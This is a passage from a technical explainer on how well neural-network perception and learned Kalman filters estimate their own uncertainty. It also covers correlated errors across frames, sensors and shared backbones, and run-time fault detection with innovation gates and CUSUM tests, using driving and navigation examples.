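Here e is the distance between the predicted and the true point, and α is a constant. For a group of pixels with the same confidence and a mean error of m, the loss is smallest when C = α/m. Deng and colleagues therefore decode the confidence as

σ̂ = α / C

which at the optimum is the mean error. This isn't a standard deviation, although the two are close (for a one-dimensional Gaussian error, the standard deviation is 1.25 times the mean absolute error). The models also compute C in a way that keeps it above 1, so σ̂ can never exceed α, however bad the image.

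The audit scored four properties. Ranking is the correlation between the order of the uncertainties and the order of the errors, level is the average ratio of error to uncertainty, and coverage is the share of errors that fall inside an interval. The slope describes how the error grows with the uncertainty. If it is 1, doubling the uncertainty doubles the error. The medians over the 168 combinations were:

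| Property | Ideal | As released | After a two-constant repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking within an image | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Level (factor off) | 1 | 2.4 | 1.11 |
| Slope | 1 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Coverage of 90% intervals | 90% | 57% | 90.5% |
| Scenes within 5 points of the intended coverage | 100% | 0% | 33% |

Ranking was the best of these, passing in 166 of the 168 combinations, though the threshold was a correlation of only 0.10. In half the combinations, the order was reversed on more than 8 percent of the images.

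The size of the uncertainty estimates was much less accurate. For the five models trained directly against measured or rendered geometry, Deng and colleagues sorted pixels into bins by confidence. In all 1,224 bins that failed, the errors were larger than the uncertainty implied. The problem was worst where confidence was highest. For MASt3R, errors were about twice the decoded uncertainty in the least confident bin and 15 times in the most confident one.

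This pattern is bad for a filter because filters weight measurements by the inverse of their variance. A filter would give MASt3R's most confident pixels about 50 times too much weight relative to the least confident ones, on top of the general overconfidence. Even the median factor of 2.4 is as large as the error in the cruise-control example with the wrong R.

### Why the confidence is wrong

DUSt3R's confidence loss works as designed on whatever data the network is currently training on, so longer training wouldn't fix its overconfidence on other data. Deng and colleagues tested whether training had stopped before the confidence reached its optimum. They kept the rest of the network fixed and trained a new confidence output on two of DUSt3R's own datasets. The new output was calibrated on the frames it trained on but overconfident on held-out frames. They also resumed training of the released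 model on one dataset. The ratio of its errors to the decoded uncertainty started at 2.79, fell to 1.10 after about 300 updates, and stayed near 1 from then on.

Other results also show networks underestimating their errors more on new scenes. MonST3R's errors were 1.38 times the estimated uncertainty on scenes it had trained on and 2.34 times on new scenes from the same datasets. For St4RTrack, the ratio rose from 0.98 to 6.05. New scenes from the same datasets are about the mildest kind of distribution shift, and a car in a new city would face a larger one.

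The meaning of the uncertainty also depends on how training defines the error e. Before computing e, training divides the predicted and the true scene by their sizes. Most of these models divide the prediction by its own size, so a scene that is uniformly 20 percent too large counts as perfect. StreamVGGT was trained on another network's output instead of measured geometry. Its uncertainty was close to right when the audit measured errors against that network's output, but too small by a factor of 2.2 against the real scene. An engineer who uses such a model's confidence for following distance needs to check how training defined error, because the definition may exclude errors in absolute distance.

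Deng and colleagues also found that poor reference data could not explain the failures. DUSt3R was just as overconfident on synthetic scenes with exact geometry, and a generous allowance for measurement noise accounted for at most 12.7 percent of the failing bins.

### A repair that works on average

Since the overconfidence grows with the confidence, multiplying by one constant isn't enough. Deng and colleagues fitted a power law with two constants for each model and dataset:

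σ̂′ = eᶜ σ̂ᵇ

The constant c corrects the level, and b corrects the slope. With MASt3R's median constants, the repair multiplies the uncertainty by about 3 where the confidence is 2, and by about 8 where it is 10. It never changes how the pixels rank by uncertainty.

They fitted the two constants on half of each dataset's scenes and tested them on the other half. The last column of the table shows the results. When they instead used constants from the other twelve datasets, the median combination was still off by a factor of 1.35, which is a large improvement on 2.4 and required no retraining.

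The repair's main weakness is that coverage is often wrong in individual scenes. About two thirds of the held-out scenes still had coverage more than five percentage points from the intended value, because the errors at a given confidence are larger in some scenes than in others. Coverage can average 90 percent across two rooms if the intervals cover 99 percent of the errors in one and 81 percent in the other. When Deng and colleagues rescaled each scene using its true geometry, 87 percent of scenes came within five points of the intended value, but a robot entering a new scene doesn't have the true geometry. Four published methods that give more weight to calibration frames resembling the current one didn't help, at least when resemblance was measured by the distribution of confidences. Deng and colleagues couldn't determine whether anything observable predicts which scenes will have large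 errors.

This is a harder version of the Aqua satellite's problem. A car drives through one scene at a time, so intervals that are too wide on some roads don't protect a passenger on a road where they are too narrow.

Not all networks are overconfident. UniDepth v2, a depth model outside the main seven, outputs an estimate of its own error, and its estimates were 3 to 34 times the actual errors. A filter that used these estimates to set R would barely use the camera. Marigold, another depth model, produces a different prediction each time it runs, so Deng and colleagues used the spread of ten predictions as the uncertainty, as one would with an ensemble. The resulting 90 percent intervals covered only 17 to 41 percent of the pixels, because the predictions were much closer to one another than to the true depth.

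### Covariance heads on frozen models

The audit tested confidences that the models' developers had trained as weights in a loss. An output trained to be a covariance might do better, and *FoundationCov* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) adds such outputs to three pretrained 3D models (VGGT, its successor VGGT-Ω and Depth Anything 3). It freezes the models, so their geometric predictions don't change, and trains small additional networks, called heads, that take the models' internal features as input. The heads output a variance for the depth at every pixel, a 6 × 6 covariance for the camera's movement and rotation between any two frames, and a covariance for the focal length. *FoundationCov* trains them on 16 datasets with the Gaussian negative log-likelihood as the loss.

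They tested the heads on datasets absent from that training, without adjusting for them. They divided the NEES by the number of quantities, so the ideal value is 1. The medians ranged from 0.54 to 2.44. These are ratios of squared quantities, so the audit's 2.4 should be compared with the square root of 2.44, about 1.6. Actual coverage differed from intended coverage by about nine percentage points on average.

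The exact reason this went better is unclear. Li and colleagues used many more datasets than the two in the audit's retraining experiment, and they gave their heads richer features. For camera movement, heads given only the model's final predictions had coverage errors of 27 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. With the internal features that combine information from several views, the coverage errors fell to between 7 and 15 points. These features evidently contain information about the model's errors that its final predictions lack. But the comparison with the audit is loose, because the two groups defined errors differently.

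Li and colleagues then replaced the constant or hand-made weights normally used in two complete camera-tracking systems with the covariances. The error in the estimated path fell by 45 percent on average over four datasets. In the best case, with a system that combines Depth Anything 3 with motion sensors, the error fell from 30 to 3.2 metres. In one configuration, it rose from 3.8 to 4.4 metres.

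A more accurate path doesn't prove that the covariance is correct, however. One of the two systems uses only images, and multiplying all its covariances by ten would leave its path unchanged, because only their relative sizes matter. The result mainly confirms that the heads identify which measurements are better. A factor of 1.6 hardly matters when the covariances are used only to weight measurements. In the cruise-control example, a filter that understates the camera's standard deviation by that much loses only about 4 percent in accuracy. The same error matters a lot for a safety margin, because Gaussian errors would exceed a margin of three stated standard deviations about 6 percent of the time instead of 0.3 percent.

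Li and colleagues list this factor as one of two limitations. It is hard to correct because its direction varies. On the same indoor dataset, the depth covariance was too small for Depth Anything 3 and too large for VGGT-Ω. The other limitation is that the covariances describe zero-mean Gaussian errors and leave out correlations between pixels, between pairs of frames, and between depth, focal length and camera movement. A filter that combines a thousand pixels will therefore treat them as independent readings, even if one misjudged surface shifted all of them.

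Two features of the tests also make the results look somewhat better than they would be for a driver. Li and colleagues rescaled the true scene to match the size of the predicted one before computing errors, so the covariance excludes any error in overall scale. They also took a median over groups of frames, which doesn't show how large the errors were in the worst groups. In one recording, VGGT-Ω wrongly rotated the frames after doorways by up to 40 degrees in one 60-frame group and by 130 to 170 degrees in two longer groups. With 60-frame groups, weighting by the predicted covariances gave a slightly larger scale error on that dataset than the simple confidence weights.

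### Filters that learn their own gain

In these examples the network supplies a measurement and a separate estimator determines how to use it. KalmanNet, from 2022, instead puts the network inside the filter. It keeps the predict-update cycle but computes the gain K from recent innovations and corrections using a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps. The engineer doesn't have to specify Q or R. Training minimises the squared error of the state estimate.

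That loss doesn't involve a covariance, and KalmanNet doesn't produce one, as *Recursive KalmanNet* (Mortada, Falcon and colleagues, 2025) points out. Without a covariance, there is no NIS to monitor and no predicted spread for a gate to use. *Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh, 2026) shows what can happen in a simulation of a radar tracking a turning target, where one radar reading in ten had a large false component. On clean readings, KalmanNet's typical position error was 53 metres, compared with 90 metres for a conventional nonlinear filter. On contaminated readings, the learned gain followed the radar, so KalmanNet's error was 355 metres, almost exactly that of the raw radar, while the conventional filter's was 115 metres.

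Several successors add a covariance. Mortada and colleagues do it with Joseph's formula, since it holds for any gain. For a single quantity, it becomes

P⁺ = (1 − K)² P⁺(previous) + B, where B = (1 − K)² Q + K² R

One network outputs K, which the filter uses to compute the first term. A second network outputs B, the part that depends on the unknown noise. Both networks train on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood of the estimation error.

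Mortada and colleagues simulated an object moving at nearly constant speed, with position readings that switched at random between a noisier and a quieter sensor. Their learned filter estimated position and speed, so the ideal average NEES was 2. It scored between 1.9 and 2.2 at five noise levels. Cholesky-KalmanNet, an earlier successor to KalmanNet, scored between 3.2 and 27. They attribute this to its training loss, which put a weight of 0.95 on accuracy and only 0.05 on the covariance. However, an ordinary Kalman filter with the correct average R also scored 2.0 at every noise level. The learned filter's mean squared error was up to about a quarter lower than the ordinary filter's.

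### When the noise changes

In that simulation, the noise had the same statistics in testing as in training. Falcon, Mortada and colleagues (2025), in a French-language paper also titled *Recursive KalmanNet*, tested the filter on noise that changed partway through. The standard deviation of the readings was 0.35 for the first 75 steps and then jumped to 1.75. They trained one copy of the filter on the same jump and two copies on constant noise at other levels. The table gives the average NEES, ideally 2, shortly before the jump and five steps after it.

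| Filter | Before the jump | After the jump |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained on the same jump | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Learned, trained on constant noise of 0.6 or 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| Learned, trained on constant noise of 0.19 or 1.91 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Kalman filter with the correct R at each step | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Kalman filter with R fixed at 1 | 1.1 | 2.5 |

All three learned filters lowered their gain after the jump and eventually settled near the best value, even though two of them had never trained on a change of noise. However, Falcon and colleagues found that these two filters produced only covariances similar to those from training. Before the jump, the filter whose lowest training noise was 0.6 overstated its uncertainty, and the one whose lowest was 0.19 understated it.

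This makes such filters harder to supervise, because an engineer who saw the estimate recover might reasonably assume that the covariance had recovered too. Five steps after the jump, the two filters still had about two and a half times the mean squared error of the filter that had trained on it. They were also slightly less accurate then than the Kalman filter with R fixed at 1, and their covariances were further off.

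### Limits on what the network may change

Some recent designs let the network correct a conventional filter only within limits. *Schur-Neural KF* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that a poorly learned gain can make the estimate worse. If the prior variance P and the measurement noise variance R are both 1, Joseph's formula gives a variance after the measurement of P⁺ = 1 − 2K + 2K², where K is the gain. When the network outputs a gain of 1.5, the variance rises from 1 to 2.5, so it would have been better to ignore the measurement.

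Their network doesn't output the gain. It corrects the covariance c between the state and the measurement, and a noise term L. For a single quantity, the filter then computes

S = c²/P + L², K = c/S, P⁺ = P − c²/S

Since S is at least c²/P, the amount c²/S that the filter subtracts can't exceed P. The new variance therefore stays between zero and the old variance, whatever the network outputs. Kim and colleagues also prove that a correction to the estimate, measured in predicted standard deviations, can't exceed the square root of the NIS. In the cruise-control example, an innovation of 3 metres has a NIS of 9/5, so the limit is 1.34 standard deviations, and the correction of 2.4 metres is 1.2 standard deviations.

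The guarantee rules out impossible covariances but doesn't make the covariance correct. If training leaves L too small, the filter is overconfident even though all these inequalities still hold.

Ko and Shafieezadeh take a similar approach. One network multiplies the engineer's Q and R by bounded factors, and another adds a bounded correction to the computed gain. They tested the filter on 11 indoor flights of a racing drone, training on ten flights and testing on the remaining one each time. The filter's 95 percent intervals contained 91.2 percent of the actual errors, compared with 53.9 percent for a version of KalmanNet that estimates its covariance with dropout and 2.8 percent for the conventional filter with fixed Q and R.

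The last number reflects that filter's settings more than the performance of conventional filters in general. Its velocity readings came from integrating the same accelerometer that drove its predictions, so the readings and predictions shared errors, and the filter had no bias state to account for them. NASA's navigators probably would not have used such a filter. Still, 91.2 percent on unseen flights is a good result, even though the test flights came from the same drone-racing dataset as the training flights.

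Results on road data have been weaker. Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet*, a project led from Mercedes-Benz, trained a KalmanNet successor with separate modules for each sensor and tested it on nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore. Its position errors were about half those of the better of two classical filters, neither of which the team had tuned intensively. A consistent filter's NEES should fall inside the 90 percent acceptance region 90 percent of the time. The learned filter's NEES fell inside it 60 percent of the time, compared with 34 and 37 percent for the classical filters.

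The region has a lower and an upper edge, so errors much smaller than the covariance implies also count against a filter. Some of the learned filter's errors were too small and others too large. After the team removed the largest 5 percent of values, the filter's median NEES was 0.44 and its mean was 4.5, compared with about 1.3 and 1.7 for a consistent filter. The covariance was too large for the typical road user and far too small for a minority, so multiplying every covariance by the same factor would improve the estimates for one group and worsen them for the other.

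## Errors that repeat across frames and across sensors

A filter can become overconfident even when the network outputs the correct variance for every image. Calibration concerns each reading separately, but the filter combines many readings as if their errors were independent, even when the network repeats the same error.

### Thirty images of one car

Suppose a camera takes 30 images of a car at a fixed distance, and the network's distance errors have a standard deviation of σ = 1 metre. If the errors are independent, averaging n readings divides the variance by n, so the average of all 30 has a standard deviation of 1/√30 = 0.18 metres. Now let successive errors have a correlation of ρ, and errors k frames apart a correlation of ρᵏ. The variance of the average is then

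(σ²/n) [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ], with k running from 1 to n − 1

For ρ = 0.95 the bracket is 19.1, which gives a standard deviation of 0.80 metres. The 30 images contain about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. In a long recording the bracket approaches (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), which is 39 here. A camera running at 30 frames per second therefore supplies less than one independent reading per second.

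How much repeated errors harm a filter depends on its gain. The cruise-control filter updates once a second with a gain of 0.8, so it relies mostly on the newest reading. Even a correlation of 0.95 between updates would only raise its typical error from 0.89 to 1.05 metres. If the filter instead uses all 30 frames per second, with the same 3.2 square metres of unpredictable motion spread over them, its gain falls to 0.28 and its computed standard deviation to 0.53 metres. With ρ = 0.95 between frames, the actual standard deviation is 0.99 metres, about the same as for a single image. The innovations also shrink, because the prediction already contains the error that the next image repeats, so a test that looks for large innovations won't detect the problem.

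### Why networks repeat their mistakes

Noise in a radar receiver differs from one echo to the next, but a network usually makes the same error on the same image, and images taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical. If an unusual body shape leads the network to overestimate a car's distance in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception components, gives the example of repeated position errors that produce a wrong speed for an oncoming car, and therefore a dangerous left turn.

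Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, studied this problem in object detectors, programs trained to locate vehicles in camera or lidar data. In one drive from the public KITTI dataset, a lidar detector lost a vehicle ahead for three frames, probably because the vehicle was far away and black, and black surfaces absorb laser light. A tracker, the software that follows objects over time, keeps a probability that each object exists. Suppose that probability starts at 99.9 percent. If the tracker treats misses as independent, with a 5 percent chance each, three misses reduce it to 11 percent. If the tracker allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 87.5 percent.

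False detections can also persist. In another recording, the detector classified a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together as a vehicle, with a confidence of only about 0.15 for each detection. In a simplified calculation, a tracker that treats such detections as independent assigns a 99.8 percent probability to a vehicle being there after four in a row.

Motro and Ghosh built a tracker that allows for both kinds of persistence, then removed each allowance in turn. The scores below combine misses, false detections and confused identities, and a perfect tracker would score 100.

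| Tracker | With a deep-network detector | With a simpler detector |
|---|---|---|
| Allows for both kinds of persistence | 86.6 | 74.7 |
| Treats misses as independent | 86.4 | 73.4 |
| Treats false detections as independent | 81.4 | 60.6 |

Persistent false detections clearly affected tracking here, but persistent misses made little difference, perhaps because the tracker already accounted for vehicles hidden behind others. The scores measure how repeated failures affect tracking, so they don't give a value of ρ for distance errors, which even this tracker assumed were independent.

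### Counting the same data twice

Many networks take in past frames as well as the current one, which usually makes each output more accurate. If a filter then combines those outputs over time, it counts every past frame more than once.

This problem arises in *TLIO* (Liu, Caruso and colleagues, 2020), a system that tracks a person wearing a headset using only accelerometers and gyroscopes. A network takes the last second of sensor data and estimates how far the person moved, with a variance. An extended Kalman filter uses this estimate as a measurement 20 times a second, so successive inputs to the network share 95 percent of their data.

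The network's variances were good when judged one reading at a time, with more than 99 percent of its errors falling within three predicted standard deviations. But Liu and colleagues multiplied the covariance by 10 before the filter used it, to compensate for the correlation over time. The formula for long recordings gives a factor of 10 when ρ is about 0.82.

They also tried networks with up to three seconds of input. The error per reading fell, but the errors became more strongly correlated, and adding up the movements produced no more accurate a path. A benchmark that scores each frame separately would therefore rank the longer input higher, even though it gives a filter no better information over a whole journey.

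As with the conventional filter in the racing-drone test, this system's predictions and measurements share errors because both come from the same sensors. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by adding random sensor biases and small tilts to the training data, which made the network's output less sensitive to them.

### One filter feeding another

Navigators had this problem long before they used neural networks. Many sensors, such as GPS receivers that output a finished position, contain their own filter. In the NASA handbook edited by Carpenter and D'Souza, James McCabe warns against passing such an output to a second filter as if it were a raw measurement. The first filter's errors persist from one output to the next, but the second filter treats them as independent. Its estimate is then biased at best and diverges at worst, even if the sensor's data sheet gives the noise accurately.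 McCabe's examples include image-processing outputs, and a network with memory fits the same description.

The problem gets worse when estimates travel in both directions. *State Estimation* (2026), a tutorial, describes two robots that take turns sending each other their estimates, and calls the result circular reasoning. Suppose both estimate the same fixed distance with independent errors, each with a variance of 1 square metre. After the first message, the receiver correctly computes a variance of 1/2. It sends this result back, and the other robot combines it with its own estimate, which the result already includes, and computes 1/3. The next two computed variances are 1/5 and 1/8. After ten messages, the computed standard deviation is 8 centimetres and the actual one is 73 centimetres, although neither robot has taken a new reading.

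The simplest remedy is to give the filter raw measurements, as Orion's navigation did when it used individual GPS ranges. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends that robots exchange innovations instead of finished estimates, since innovations are closer to independent. For a camera, the equivalent is to use a network that processes one image at a time and let only the filter combine information over time. This removes the double counting, but the network will still repeat its mistakes about the same car from frame to frame.

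Another remedy is to add a bias state for the persistent part of the error, but McCabe points out that engineers then have to choose its variance and time constant before flight. For a network, those values may differ between a clear motorway and a wet city street. Filters that use the finished output of star trackers have worked without a bias state, but only where engineers knew that the errors were nearly unbiased and nearly independent over time.

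### Covariance intersection

When nobody knows the correlation between two estimates, an engineer can combine them in a way that is safe for any correlation. Covariance intersection does this by choosing a weight ω between 0 and 1 and computing

P⁻¹ = ω P_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P_B⁻¹

x = P [ω P_A⁻¹ x_A + (1 − ω) P_B⁻¹ x_B]

Ordinary fusion of independent estimates adds their inverse variances, each with a weight of 1. Covariance intersection uses weights that add up to 1, so it never counts the same information twice. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the simplest case, two estimates of one quantity with a variance of 1 each. Ordinary fusion computes a variance of 1/2, while covariance intersection leaves it at 1, which is the right bound because any error the two estimates share remains in their average.

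For a single quantity, covariance intersection can do no better than keep the more accurate estimate. It is more useful when each estimate is more accurate for a different quantity. Suppose a camera's variance is 1 for a car's sideways position and 16 for its distance, and a radar's variances are 16 and 1. With ω = 1/2, the combined variance is 1.88 for both quantities. If the errors were known to be independent, it could be 0.94, so the protection doubles the variance.

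For the 30 images of one car, covariance intersection would leave the standard deviation at 1 metre, which is close to the actual 0.80 and far safer than 0.18. Split covariance intersection, a variant, is less pessimistic, but the engineer must know which part of each error is independent. If half of each variance in the simplest case is independent, the combined variance is 0.75.

Both methods assume that the individual covariances are large enough. Most of the 3D models in the calibration audit didn't meet that condition, and covariance intersection doesn't correct an overconfident input.

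### When two detectors miss together

The same mistake is possible with several sensors at a single moment. Suppose two detectors each miss one object in 1,000. If each misses with probability p and their misses have a correlation of φ, the probability that both miss the same object is

p² + φ p (1 − p)

With φ = 0, this happens one time in a million. Raising φ to just 0.001 doubles that rate, and raising it to 0.1 makes the rate about one in 10,000, a hundred times what it is at φ = 0.

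*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) uses the p² figure for a car with two separate sensing systems, one of which works without a camera. Separating the systems removes some shared causes of failure, such as mud on a shared lens, but they can still fail together without sharing any parts. Suppose there is fog 1 percent of the time, and each detector misses one object in 10 in fog and none otherwise. Each then misses one object in 1,000 overall. Even if their misses in fog are independent, both detectors miss the same object once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). The fog alone produces a correlation of about 0.1 between their misses.

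### Independently written programs

A common-mode failure occurs when redundant parts fail from the same cause. Software engineers hoped to avoid it through N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and a computer takes the majority answer. The method's predicted reliability depends on the teams making different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They used 27 programs by students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. All 27 passed an acceptance test of 200 cases and then ran on a million more. They were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs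 failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times the 126 or so that independence would predict. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those too, although independence would predict only 0.3 shared failures for that pair.

Knight and Leveson found that several students had made similar errors in geometry, and they didn't find the cause in the specification. One such error was assuming that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which fails at limited numerical precision. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They limited their conclusion to this application and wrote that N-version programming might still help, though less than the theory predicted.

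A recent repetition supports both halves of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies and tested the 48 programs that passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million from 387 to 131. If failures had been independent, that average would have been about 0.3.

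### Networks that fail on the same images

Separately trained networks have more in common than those programmers did, because they often learn from the same data. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) examined sixteen networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that they tended to misclassify the same images, even when their architectures differed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two networks with the same architecture but very different training images generally shared fewer errors than two networks with different architectures trained on the same images. An engineer who wants networks that make different mistakes should therefore probably change the training data before the architecture.

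In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) measured shared errors in a driving simulator. They counted both missed objects and false detections, starting from the YOLOv8n detector.

| Detectors | Errors common to all of them |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% |
| YOLOv8n on two cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% |
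| YOLOv8n and FCOS | 7.8% |
| Five detectors with different architectures | 4.4% |

If two detectors erred independently at roughly the first one's rate, both would be wrong about 4 percent of the time. Two versions of YOLO were both wrong almost four times as often as that. Architecture made a real difference in this test, and redundancy helped in every row. But five independent detectors with the first one's error rate would all be wrong about 0.03 percent of the time, and these five were all wrong about 150 times as often.

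### Detectors built on one backbone

Detectors can also fail together because engineers often train several heads on one pretrained foundation model, called the backbone. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows why sharing a backbone can raise the rate of joint errors. Let q be the probability that a detector built on a particular backbone fails on a given input. Two detectors on separate backbones both fail with probability (E[q])², where E is the average over possible backbones. If they share a backbone, the probability is E[q²], which is at least as large.

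Suppose one backbone in ten has a blind spot for trailers seen from the side. Detectors built on it miss half of these trailers, and detectors built on other backbones miss none, so the average miss rate is 5 percent. Two detectors on the same backbone both miss a trailer 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.25 percent for two on separate backbones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* adds that retraining the upper layers can't generally repair a blind spot in the backbone.

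The experimental evidence is less clear. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data reliably made failures coincide, but that the effect of sharing a foundation model depended on how engineers adapted it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a model for images and text and a related text-only model both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. For two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection, the figure was over 99 percent. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so better models may not make redundancy work better. These results come from answers to questions, and the figures for distance errors could be quite different.

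An engineer shouldn't treat two outputs of one backbone as two independent sensors. For example, one output might give the distance to a car, while another gives the car's outline, which software uses to calculate a second distance. An error in how the backbone processes the image can make both distances wrong. A filter that assumes their errors are independent would count their agreement as extra evidence.

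### Different physics

The argument for redundancy is strongest when the sensors measure different things. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, points out that radar works well in bad weather but can respond to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Cameras and lidar both suffer in fog, heavy rain and snow, but the paper expects them to make different mistakes. The camera would miss objects, and the lidar would report objects that aren't there because its light reflects off particles in the air. The paper therefore concludes that their errors are still approximately independent.

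The argument is plausible for many situations, and radar in particular seems likely to share fewer causes of error with a camera than a second camera would. But a correlation of 0.001 is enough to double the joint miss rate, so errors that are "approximately" independent may not be independent enough. Some objects are difficult for both cameras and lidar. A distant black car at night, for example, is hard to see in an image and returns little laser light. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) found that networks can make correlated errors even with different sources of data, though it notes that its results don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar.

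Different sensors also depend on common software. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists frozen frames and delays that corrupt data before the system combines it across sensors, and combinations of wear and weather that look like ordinary clutter. In the Tempe crash, radar and lidar both detected the woman, but the tracking software that processed their detections failed. A third kind of sensor would not have helped if its detections had gone through the same software.

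Measuring the joint miss rate directly would avoid assuming independence, but it takes a lot of data. An engineer needs about three million independent encounters without a joint miss to show with 95 percent confidence that two detectors miss together less than once in a million objects. Thirty images of one car count as little more than one encounter. Butler and Finelli studied software that must be far more reliable than this in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, and concluded that no feasible experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions of it fail independently.

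## Detecting a bad measurement at run time

Since nobody can show in advance that several sensors will rarely fail together, engineers also check each measurement as it arrives. The true state is unknown on the road, so they have to compare the measurement with a value computed from other information and treat a large disagreement as a sign that something is wrong.

### Residuals and gates

Engineers call such a disagreement a residual. In a Kalman filter, the obvious residual is the innovation. An innovation of 6 metres may be ordinary for one filter and nearly impossible for another, so engineers use the normalized innovation squared (NIS), which is the squared innovation divided by its predicted variance S.

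If the filter is consistent and its errors are Gaussian, the NIS follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard Gaussian variables. The number of variables in the sum is called the degrees of freedom, and here it equals the number of measured quantities. The engineer chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate and looks up the matching threshold.

In the cruise-control example, S is 5 square metres. For one degree of freedom, 1 percent of healthy NIS values exceed 6.63, so the gate rejects any reading more than √(6.63 × 5) = 5.8 metres from the prediction. If the prediction is 30 metres, a reading of 33 metres has an NIS of 1.8 and passes, while a reading of 45 metres has an NIS of 45 and fails. The gate also rejects one good reading in 100, which does little harm because another arrives a second later.

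In the handbook edited by Carpenter and D'Souza, Cheryl Gramling calls gating unnecessary for a linear filter but essential for an extended Kalman filter, even with perfectly Gaussian sensors, because a very large innovation can move the estimate beyond the range where the filter's linear approximation holds. Gramling also recommends a three-way switch for each type of measurement. "Accept" applies the gate, "inhibit" rejects every reading, and "force" uses every reading whatever the gate's result. Spacecraft operators need "force" when they can see that the gate is wrong.

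### Finding the faulty sensor

A failed test shows that the reading and the prediction disagree, but either could be wrong. With more sensors, an engineer can often find the source of the error by repeating the test with one sensor left out at a time.

Suppose a camera, a radar and a lidar each measure the same distance with a variance of 1, and read 45, 33 and 33.5 metres. The best fit is their average, 37.2 metres. The squared residuals add up to 92, far above 9.21, the 99 percent threshold for two degrees of freedom (three readings minus one estimated quantity). Removing the camera reduces the sum to 0.125, while removing only the radar or only the lidar leaves it above 60. So the system excludes the camera and continues with the average of the other two readings, 33.25 metres.

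A bank of filters applies the same idea over time. Each filter leaves out a different sensor, so when one sensor fails, one filter has never used its data. Ten sensors require ten filters, plus 45 more to cover every pair of simultaneous failures. Alternatively, each filter can assume a particular fault, such as a frozen camera, and the system looks for the filter whose predictions best match the readings.

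*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) predicts a perception system's outputs under each fault hypothesis and uses the robot's control inputs to make faults easier to tell apart. For example, a camera that overstates every distance by 20 percent appears to work correctly while the car is stationary behind a parked truck. If the wheel sensors then measure 10 metres of forward travel, the camera's estimate of the distance to the truck falls by 12 metres instead of 10.

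Knowing which sensor failed makes a milder response possible. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive--Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has separate residual thresholds for each sensor. It makes an emergency stop if the satellite positioning and lidar residuals both exceed their critical thresholds, but enters a degraded mode if just one of them does.

All of this relies on the healthy sensors outnumbering the faulty ones. If the camera and the radar both read 45 metres and the lidar correctly reads 33, leaving out the lidar gives a perfect fit, so the system excludes the only correct sensor.

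### A slow drift

A gate compares each reading with a prediction based partly on earlier readings. If the readings drift slowly enough, the prediction drifts with them, and the gate may not detect the error.

Suppose the camera's reading drifts by 0.1 metres per second. The filter in the cruise-control example has a gain of 0.8, so each update absorbs 80 percent of the innovation and leaves 20 percent for the next one. If the drift adds d metres to every innovation, then

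d = 0.1 + 0.2 d

which gives d = 0.125 metres. After 50 seconds the reading is 5 metres too long and so, within 3 centimetres, is the estimate. But the innovations normally vary with a standard deviation of 2.24 metres, so an extra 0.125 metres is invisible to the gate.

Engineers use cumulative tests to find small persistent faults. A common one, the CUSUM test, keeps a running total g and updates it with each innovation ν:

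g = max(0, previous g + ν/√S − 0.5)

Ordinary innovations average zero, so subtracting 0.5 each time pulls the total back down. If the innovations are persistently positive, the total climbs, and the test raises an alarm when it passes a limit such as 5. With these settings, a healthy filter triggers a false alarm about every 940 readings, and a shift of one standard deviation triggers an alarm after about 10. A one-sided gate with the same false-alarm rate would take about 50 readings to detect that shift. A second total, with the sign reversed, detects persistently negative innovations.

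Even this test fails on the slow drift, which shifts the innovations by only 0.056 standard deviations. The average time to an alarm would fall from about 16 minutes to 10, by which time the camera would be almost 60 metres off.

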